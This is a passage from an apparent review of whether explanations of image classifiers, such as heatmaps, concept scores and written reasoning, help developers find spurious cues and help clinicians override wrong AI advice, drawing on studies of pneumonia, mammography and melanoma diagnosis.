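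The alternative is to build the explanation into the classifier, as *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) does. The first part of such a model scores a list of named concepts, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and the second part calculates the label from those scores alone. If the score for bone spurs is wrong, a doctor can correct it and get a new label. On knee X-rays and bird pictures, these models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and correcting the concept scores made them more accurate.

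The design guarantees that the label depends on the scores, but not that the scores measure what their names suggest. If every long-muzzled animal in the training pictures stands in snow, the "long muzzle" score may respond to snow. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that small differences between scores, such as 0.58 and 0.62, can also carry information that is not on the list of concepts. In either case, the overseer sees a plausible concept when the label may depend on a spurious cue.

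Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. On her account, any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the original unnecessary. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user does not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

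Rudin also denies that making a model interpretable usually makes it less accurate. For data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of past offences, simple models often do as well as complicated ones. A short list of rules predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that US courts use. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures, so the explanation has the form "this wing looks like that wing".

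The first argument is weaker when the explanation concerns a single output. In the example with two patches, LIME's formula matched the classifier's score for every combination of animal and snow. The formula was completely faithful for that photograph, but it could not replace the classifier because it could not classify another one. The mixed results of the faithfulness tests do support the rest of the argument, which is that it is hard to know which explanations to believe.

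The claim about accuracy is harder to extend to images, because a single pixel has no meaning on its own and a network has to turn pixels into concepts. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues tested the networks that compare parts of pictures. They found that compressing a picture, a change people barely notice, could alter which parts the network treated as similar. The explanation "this wing looks like that wing" was then accurate by the network's measure of similarity but not by the viewer's.

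Under the override rule, if an interpretable classifier makes 20 more errors per 1,000 scans than an opaque one, its readable basis has to help radiologists catch at least those 20, without adding so many needless overrides that the gain disappears. If the two are equally accurate, the case for the interpretable one is strong, because it removes one source of error without increasing the others. Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces an opaque model for such decisions should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, which would let a hospital see the difference in accuracy before choosing.

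## Can explanations reveal a spurious cue that nobody suspected?

Ribeiro and colleagues already knew that their wolf–dog classifier relied on snow when they asked students to judge it. A hospital that buys a classifier does not have that knowledge, and the cue may be something nobody there has thought of. Explanations have exposed unsuspected cues in real systems, but so have tests on outside data and close inspection of the pictures. In the main controlled experiment, people who were unaware of a planted cue did not clearly reject the classifier that relied on it, even when they were shown explanations.

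### A tag on the horse photographs

The best-known success is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. The team compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other used an older technique based on statistical summaries of small patches of the picture. The team made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the pixels.

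On pictures of horses, the network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider. In one picture, the older classifier's heatmap was brightest over a small line of text in the lower left corner that gave the photograph's source. The researchers then checked the collection and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Nobody had noticed this pattern, and people rarely look through thousands of training pictures.

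They then tested their suspicion by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's "horse" score but hardly affected the network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

The ordinary test had shown little sign of the spurious cue. On average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with an object above those without it, the older classifier scored 80.5 for horses and the network 81.6. The older classifier's high score on horses would have been a weak clue, even though it trailed the network by 14 points on cows and 24 on sheep, because it also kept up with the network on chairs and sofas.

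Lapuschkin and colleagues do not report how accurate the classifier was on horse pictures without tags, so we cannot tell from their results how much its performance dropped. The edited pictures show that the classifier relied on the tag, but not how often this would have caused errors in use.

### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Looking at heatmaps one by one is slow, so the same team developed a way to sort them. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, has four steps:

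1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link heatmaps that resemble each other, and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Show people the most distinct groups.

The third step uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links. These numbers summarise the matrix's structure. If the heatmaps form k groups with no links from one group to another, exactly k eigenvalues are zero. Real heatmaps rarely separate perfectly, but a large jump after the k-th smallest eigenvalue still suggests k groups.

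For the older classifier's horse pictures, the method found four groups of heatmaps. One group marked a horse and rider, another marked hurdles and other signs of riding, and the other two marked the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. The classifier therefore had several ways of recognising a horse, and someone who looked at only a few heatmaps might have seen only the sensible ones.

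The method also exposed a fault in the neural network, which until then had seemed the more reliable of the two models. The network accepts only square pictures, so a program filled the empty margins by repeating the edge pixels. The edges of aeroplane pictures were usually sky, so the margins were mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use them as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this. When they filled the margins differently, the network's output changed strongly.

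The aeroplane case is the strongest evidence that explanations can reveal an unsuspected cue. Nobody had planted the cue, people had missed it in the same heatmaps, and an independent test confirmed it. But it is one success, and Lapuschkin and colleagues did not measure how many cues the method misses or how often a suspicious group turns out to be harmless. Because the method compares heatmaps by position, it probably works best for cues that keep appearing in the same place, such as a margin or a corner. Someone still has to look at each group and recognise that something is wrong.

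### When outside data came first

The pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals was discovered differently, by testing it on X-rays from elsewhere. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They measured its performance by the AUC, the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without, which is 0.5 for guessing. The network reached 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two institutions but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figure is uncertain (0.745 to 0.885) because the set contained just 39 cases of pneumonia, but even the top of that range is well below 0.931.

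The reason was that pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%). As a result, Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases, and the NIH supplied 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia. Ranking the X-rays by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues confirmed this with training sets that had the same overall rate of pneumonia but divided the cases differently between the institutions.

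| Pneumonia rate in training | AUC on held-out X-rays | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the institution predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the usual held-out test and the worse it did elsewhere. A developer who used that test to choose among these networks would have picked the worst one for Indiana.

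A simpler check would also have pointed to the problem. When the team scored the original network on each institution separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The check needs neither an explanation nor outside data, but someone has to think of splitting the results by institution.

Heatmaps came later and showed only part of the cue. The researchers trained a second network to identify the institution, which it did correctly for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal token described earlier, which technicians use to mark left and right. Covering the token would not solve the problem, however. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the institution with at least 95% certainty. The cue was spread over most of the image, perhaps because of differences in scanning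 or file compression.

### Looking at the pictures

In the same study, the researchers found a cue by eye. A network could tell X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error in 6,254 images. The images showed that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a pneumonia classifier could use the difference between departments even within one hospital. Zech and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy would depend on that difference.

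Testing on outside data can also miss a spurious cue if the cue is just as common there. For example, doctors use the chest tubes mentioned earlier to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). A classifier that detects the tubes could do well at every hospital that uses them, yet miss untreated patients. Zech and colleagues based this warning on medical practice, not on a test. To expose such a cue, a tester has to score patients with and without tubes separately, which a doctor is more likely to think of than an engineer.

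### A controlled test with planted cues

Published successes overstate how well a method works, because cues that go unnoticed are never reported. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, avoided this problem by planting cues in hand X-rays sorted by stage of growth, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection they linked one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag "MGH" marked children who had not reached puberty.

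They then checked which classifiers had learned the cue. They took pictures that had no cue and that the classifier had not put in the linked class, added the cue, and counted how many moved to that class. They called a classifier faulty if more than 85% moved, and sound only if fewer than 10% moved for all three cues and every class.

Three measures compare the resulting heatmaps:

- **Known cue:** how closely the faulty classifier's heatmap for a picture with the cue matches an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
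- **Cause for concern:** how similar the heatmaps of faulty and sound classifiers are for pictures without the cue. A high value is bad, because nothing about the faulty classifier looks unusual.
- **False alarm:** how similar the heatmaps of faulty and sound classifiers are for pictures with the cue. A high value is bad, because the sound classifier looks faulty.

The similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows results for hand X-rays. Its "other methods" are plain gradient maps, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

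| Measure | Tag, other methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, other methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

When the picture contained a tag, the heatmaps marked it fairly well. They did not mark the blur, even though the researchers knew exactly where it was. Guided backpropagation marked the tag best but also raised the most false alarms. This fits the earlier finding that its heatmaps hardly depend on what the network has learned.

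The false alarms are a serious problem. On dog pictures with a tag, the heatmaps of classifiers that ignored the tag still had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 to the ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. An overseer who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not conclude that the classifier relied on it.

The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag, but by their own scale, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean the heatmaps of faulty and sound classifiers looked quite different. The measure does not show how much two sound classifiers would differ, so the difference may be ordinary variation between networks. Even if the tag caused it, the difference would help an overseer only if it looked like a fault, and an overseer usually has no sound classifier to compare with.

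The measure also assumes that the viewer sees only pictures without the cue. This could be true of a hospital that buys a classifier trained elsewhere. But developers have the training pictures, where the cue is common, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found the horse tag by looking at pictures that contained it.

The team also tested concept scores (TCAV) and lists of influential training pictures. Concept scores revealed reliance on the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for those concepts by name, with fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but they did not reveal reliance on the blur. The scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, gave no sign of a problem. The lists of influential training pictures helped only when the researchers started from a picture containing the cue.

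Another method, ACE, is meant to find concepts without a list of them by cutting pictures into segments and grouping the segments. The cutting step isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples tested and did not work for the stripe or the blur.

### What 200 people concluded

The same paper includes an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

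| Explanation | Sound, not told | Faulty, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation led the uninformed participants to reject the faulty classifier conclusively; their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale. Among participants who knew about possible cues, only those shown concept scores rejected it. This is unsurprising, since including the tag in a list of concepts nearly identifies it as the spurious cue.

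Still, explanations had some effect on the uninformed groups. Their median rating of the faulty classifier on a five-point scale was 3 with any explanation and 4 without, a statistically reliable difference. Influential training pictures seem to have made people more suspicious in general, because they rated the sound classifier 3 as well. With heatmaps and concept scores, people rated the sound classifier one point higher than the faulty one, which suggests they could tell the two apart a little. But these medians are coarse, and informed participants without explanations preferred the faulty classifier, so a one-point difference means little by itself.

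These results fit the husky experiment better than they might seem to, because nearly half of its students had named the snow or background before they saw any explanation. The heatmaps may have confirmed a suspicion that many students were close to forming anyway.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that some explanations may be effective. They first criticised the three measures. In a toy task with simple shapes and a striped cue, they used the known-cue measure to score a perfect set of heatmaps and a set of pure noise. The perfect set scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965, so a nearly perfect score may not show that heatmaps are informative.

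Their alternative tests whether a computer can tell from an explanation if a classifier is faulty. For each cue, they trained 100 classifiers that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a detector to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 classifiers of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. The score is the share of explanations that the detector labels correctly, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

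The idea comes from information theory. For an ideal detector, the average loss in bits would be

1 − D(faulty, sound)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if faulty and sound classifiers produce the same range of explanations and 1 if the two ranges do not overlap. Real detectors fall short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. The table shows the range of accuracy across three planted cues: a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole picture.

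| Explanation | Flat shapes | 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training pictures | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

In the 3D scenes, the detector identified the faulty classifiers from their heatmaps almost perfectly. It succeeded even on pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to classes unrelated to it, where a person sees nothing unusual. Learning the cue had apparently changed how the network processed everything else, which altered its heatmaps even for those pictures.

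The explanations do contain information about the fault, so they fail to help people partly because of how they are presented. But the detector was trained on 70 classifiers with the same cue it was meant to detect. A hospital that wanted such a detector would have to build many classifiers with the same fault, so it would need to know the fault already. Cardozo and colleagues trained and scored a separate detector for each cue, so they do not show that a detector trained on stripes would recognise a classifier that relies on a tag. The detector would also only label a classifier "faulty" or "sound", which might be enough to justify withdrawing it but would not show a developer what to repair.

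### Newer models and AI auditors

Many recent image classifiers start from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data that developers adapt to particular tasks. A spurious cue can still mislead such a network, even after it has seen a vast range of pictures. Fel and colleagues took DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels, and trained it further to separate land birds from water birds, using pictures in which the background always matched the kind of bird. In the group it handled worst, it was right only 51.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

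They then penalised the network during training for relying on the background, which raised this figure to between 93% and 97.7%. They first had to find the direction in the network's activity that corresponds to the background, by showing the network 64 birds on both land and water. This required knowing about the cue in advance, so the method does not discover unsuspected cues.

The repair can also fail without anyone noticing. When the penalty always applied to the original direction, the network learned to encode the background in a new direction that the penalty did not cover. When the researchers re-estimated the direction every 50 training steps, accuracy in the worst group rose from about 85% to 95%. A developer who checks a repaired classifier only with the original detector could therefore wrongly conclude that the cue is gone.

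The chest X-ray audit by Fel and colleagues comes closer to searching for an unknown cue. They trained a classifier on 576 X-rays showing both a collapsed lung and a drain, and 576 showing neither. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity of the underlying network into 12,288 features, and kept the 120 that best separated the two diagnoses. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, described what each feature responded to and scored it from 0 to 10. One version of the agent scored how clearly the feature marked a tube, drain or similar device, while the other scored how likely it was to be a spurious cue of any kind.

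Although neither version was given labels showing which patients had drains, both gave high scores to features that follow a drain across the chest. The general version also picked out heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and the black strip along its edge.

Without repair, the classifier was right for 33.3% of the patients in its worst group. Training on a balanced set, with equal numbers of patients with and without drains for each diagnosis, raised this to 56.0%. Several of the repairs based on the agents' choices did at least as well.

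The audit still falls short of a true test with an unknown cue, because knowledge of the drains entered it at several points:

- The researchers chose a task with a drain cue in advance and made the drain match the diagnosis perfectly.
- The instructions to the general version mentioned medical equipment.
- The 600 X-rays used to locate the agents' concepts inside the network were balanced for drains.
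- The researchers tuned the repair on X-rays with drain labels.

The leads, text and image edges are the more interesting result, because nobody had set them up as cues. However, the experiment did not test whether the classifier relied on each of them. The final accuracy is also modest, since 56% accuracy in a group is hardly better than guessing. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The audit may have removed much of the harm done by the drain, but it did not produce a classifier that a hospital could use.

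### Cues that persist inside the network

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report that image classifiers keep using visual cues after their removal. "Removal" has a special meaning here. If someone edits the snow out of a photograph before the classifier receives it, the classifier has no snow to use. Wang and Lu instead let the classifier start on the original picture and then intervene partway through the calculation. At one layer, they replace the activity at the cue's location with the activity from a version of the picture without the cue. They then measure how much of the cue's effect this undoes:

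W = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score for the edited picture)

Suppose a picture's "wolf" score is 5 with snow and 1 without. If replacing the activity at an early layer lowers the score to 1.4, the replacement has removed 3.6 of the 4 points that snow added, so W is 0.9. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 4.6, W is 0.1.

In tests with two kinds of network on pictures of birds and cars, W eventually dropped and stayed low for 86% to 93% of the combinations of picture and cue, typically about 60% of the way through the network. By then the information had spread to other locations, so changing the original one no longer helped. Heatmaps computed from late layers may also fail to show where the cue entered, because the location that matters in those layers can be different. Wang and Lu did not test this inference.

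They also built a repair that replaces the cue's activity at a layer chosen for each picture. The layer is meant to be one where the cue's information has begun to spread, but replacing the activity at the original location still undoes much of its effect. On the bird pictures, the repair raised accuracy in the worst group from 75.8% to 93.8%. On the car pictures, which have two spurious cues, it raised it from 47.7% to 77.3%. But the method needs a mask showing where the cue is, so someone must already have found the cue.

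None of these newer methods has passed a rigorous test with an unknown cue. Such a test would give an auditor a mix of sound and faulty classifiers without revealing what the cues were, then count both the faults found and the false alarms. Grouping heatmaps has uncovered a genuine unknown cue, but it has not been tested this way. AI agents might do well because they can examine thousands of features without tiring, though they too can only flag what they recognise as irrelevant.

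### Finding the cue before use

Explanations are more useful for finding unsuspected spurious cues before a system goes into service than during a shift. A developer can treat a heatmap as a hint and test it by adding the suspected cue to pictures, or removing it, and running the classifier again. For example, a developer who saw the tags highlighted on the dog pictures could paste a tag onto a hundred pictures and drop the suspicion if the classifier's answers hardly changed. A radiologist with one urgent scan usually can't run such a test, so a false alarm may lead to a needless override.

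As with the snow classifier, even confirming the cue does little to help overseers decide which outputs to override, because a tagged picture labelled "horse" usually did contain a horse. Removing the tags and retraining would prevent errors caused by the tags in all later pictures, including those from places where tags appear on cars.

Whether to repair a classifier or withdraw it depends on what the cue is and who controls the classifier. Developers can crop out a tag or fill a margin differently. They cannot crop out a hospital's signature that covers most of an X-ray, but they can train on data in which pneumonia is equally common at each hospital. When Zech and colleagues did this, the gap in AUC between the held-out test images and the Indiana images almost vanished, although both AUCs were only about 0.73. A hospital that cannot retrain a purchased classifier can use it only for patients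 on whom it works, or stop using it.

Failing to find a spurious cue is weak grounds for keeping a classifier in use, because the heatmaps did not reveal the blur even when the researchers knew where it was. A clean result can also become outdated. If a hospital buys new scanners for one department, a classifier later trained on that department's images may pick up a cue that did not exist when the developers looked.

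## Do people with explanations override the right judgements?

Developers can test a suspected cue before a system goes into service, but an overseer on duty has to judge one output at a time. An explanation helps if the overseer overrides more of the wrong outputs without rejecting too many of the right ones. Researchers usually test this with vignettes, prepared cases where they already know whether the system's advice is right. In most of these experiments, explanations did little to help people catch errors, and in some they made people readier to accept advice, whether right or wrong. A few experiments found better decisions with explanations, but the gains were small or had other likely causes.

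### How people respond to wrong advice

People often accept automated recommendations and disregard evidence against them, a tendency called automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), measured it in 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, the radiologist saw a BI-RADS category, a standard code that guides the next step in care, which an AI system had supposedly suggested. The radiologist then chose a category. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

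| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Radiologists must have overridden the system whenever they chose the correct category after a wrong suggestion or an incorrect category after a right one. The inexperienced radiologists therefore overrode 20.3% of the right suggestions and at least 19.8% of the wrong ones. If every error they made after a wrong suggestion copied that suggestion, their d′ was about zero, meaning they overrode right and wrong suggestions about equally often. On the same assumption, d′ was about 0.2 for the middle group and 0.8 for the most experienced. The true values may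 be higher, because a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion and choose another wrong category.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the system was simulated, its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and the readings had no consequences for patients. Diagnostic Imaging adds that the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged unaided. The radiologists may also have had some explanation of the advice. A caption in the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes an interface that could display a heatmap. Since the suggestions were staged, the heatmap could not have shown the basis of a real classifier's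 output.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests that expertise can protect readers from false alarms on a task they know well.

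Expertise may offer less protection when a system misses something. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service looked at 60 examinations. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it.

Automation bias may also be part of a wider tendency to follow advice. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

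### How well people discriminate without extra explanations

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 fictional cases each, 10 with right recommendations and 11 with wrong ones. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0 and a criterion, the amount of evidence of error a person requires before overriding, of about 0.5. Participants could therefore tell right recommendations from wrong ones to some extent, but they leaned towards accepting.

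Participants gained ten points for each right decision and lost ten for each wrong one. Because slightly more recommendations were wrong than right, they should have leaned slightly towards rejecting them. But at their level of sensitivity, even the best criterion would have raised their share of right decisions only from 66% to about 69%. To do much better, they would have needed to get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

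The calculation is approximate because Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing responses as rejections. They also did not vary the explanations, so their study is only a point of comparison. Participants reported trusting wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than right ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. An experiment that measures only trust could therefore miss much of the over-reliance.

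### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the closest test of whether heatmaps help overseers reject biased advice. Their randomised trial, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023, involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it.

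Clinicians first judged two cases without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then judged six cases with AI predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The table shows the change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points.

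| Predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased models | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan news article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. In the article's example, the patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway.

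The heatmaps recovered 2.3 percentage points of the lost accuracy, but this was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful benefit is still possible. Even so, clinicians who saw the heatmaps remained well below the roughly 73% accuracy they would have had if they had ignored the biased models.

The published averages do not give separate override rates for right and wrong advice, so d′ cannot be calculated. A change in criterion alone would normally improve decisions under one kind of model and worsen them under the other. Accuracy was slightly higher with heatmaps under both, which is consistent with a small gain in sensitivity, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

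The heatmaps were faithful enough in showing the model's unsound basis, but they still helped little. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the marks lay outside the lungs, work out that the model was responding to something other than disease, and then set its prediction aside. The heatmap showed bones, and the clinician had to infer that they indicated age. Snow behind a wolf is much easier to interpret. Jabbour says in the article that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

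The trial also gave clinicians little chance to learn, because each saw only three biased predictions, mixed with three from an ordinary model. Clinicians who used one biased model for months might see the same odd marks often enough to suspect the whole system. The trial is therefore better evidence about overriding single outputs than about withdrawing a system.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

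Written reasoning can name a cue that a heatmap only points to, so it might work better than a heatmap. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written reasoning in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, which gave 2,020 assessments. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, but the radiologists wrote their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

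The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without help. The other three received output from GPT-4, already an old model when the study appeared in April 2026. One of these groups saw an answer with little or no explanation, another saw a list of five likely diagnoses with short justifications, and the third saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

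Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only the answer. The second difference matters for judging explanations, but it is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, and it was not statistically significant by the usual standard after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills.

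Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but their breakdown offers little support for this. The table shows how often the model was right in each format and how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's. For the list, only the first item counts.

| | Bare answer | List of five | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
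| Followed when diagnosis and explanation were right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed when only the diagnosis was right | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed when only the explanation was right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Followed when both were wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning followed 30.4% of the advice, and those who saw only the diagnosis followed 30.6%. If the reasoning had exposed errors, the first figure should have been lower. Comparing cases where both were right with cases where both were wrong gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 for each group, so there is no sign that reasoning improved sensitivity in these cases.

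The results for right diagnoses with wrong explanations also cast doubt on the paper's account. If the radiologists had been checking the steps, they should have hesitated over flawed reasoning, but they rightly followed 94.0% of these diagnoses, slightly more than when the reasoning was sound. This suggests that they judged the diagnosis by what they knew of such cases rather than by the quality of the argument.

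Better advice explains part of the higher accuracy. The model was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave only an answer, a net difference of one case in 20. Radiologists followed right diagnoses about 90% of the time, so one extra right diagnosis in 20 could raise their accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. Most of the rest could come from radiologists in the reasoning group being more willing to follow right diagnoses.

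To remove the effect of better advice, Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model's output was either right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with the bare answer, a difference that was not significant. They caution that this also excludes the cases where the advice mattered most. When they kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, accuracy was still significantly higher with reasoning. That is evidence of some benefit beyond better advice, but it does not show that the benefit came from catching errors.

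The claim holds better against the list of five. Radiologists with the list followed 80.0% of the diagnoses when both parts were wrong, which lowers d′ to about 0.3. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of options seems complete, so doctors stop looking for a diagnosis that is not on it. The list may therefore do more harm than a single answer, even though it seems to leave more possibilities open.

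These wrong-advice rates rest on few cases. The model was 80% accurate on 20 patients, so it made only four errors in the reasoning group, and not all of them matched its errors in the other formats. The model alone also did better than every group of radiologists. This makes the study a poor setting for showing the value of overriding, since the radiologists would have done better by accepting all of the model's advice.

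Another trial of GPT-4, by Goh and colleagues, found no clear gain. Sánchez reports that 50 physicians worked through complex cases with their usual resources, and some could also consult the model. Median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not vary the explanations or measure why the physicians failed to benefit, but it suggests that people may not recognise good advice even when the model can explain it at length.

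A smaller positive result comes from dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists judged skin lesions first with plain AI advice and then with explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of other lesions they recognised, was 79.9% with the advice alone and 82.7% with explanations. The difference was statistically significant, though 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. These accuracy figures combine cases where the advice was right and cases where it was wrong, so they don't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the system's errors or accepted more of its correct outputs.

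### Fifty-one studies of clinicians

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched the literature up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image classifiers. Of these, 37 included heatmaps or similar methods. The table counts only studies that measured an outcome directly.

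| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Avoiding uncritical acceptance of errors | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last row is the most relevant to overriding, but also the shortest and least favourable. More trust is not a benefit in itself, because a clinician who trusts every output more will accept more errors. The two positive studies in the last row used special designs to make clinicians compare alternatives or slow down.

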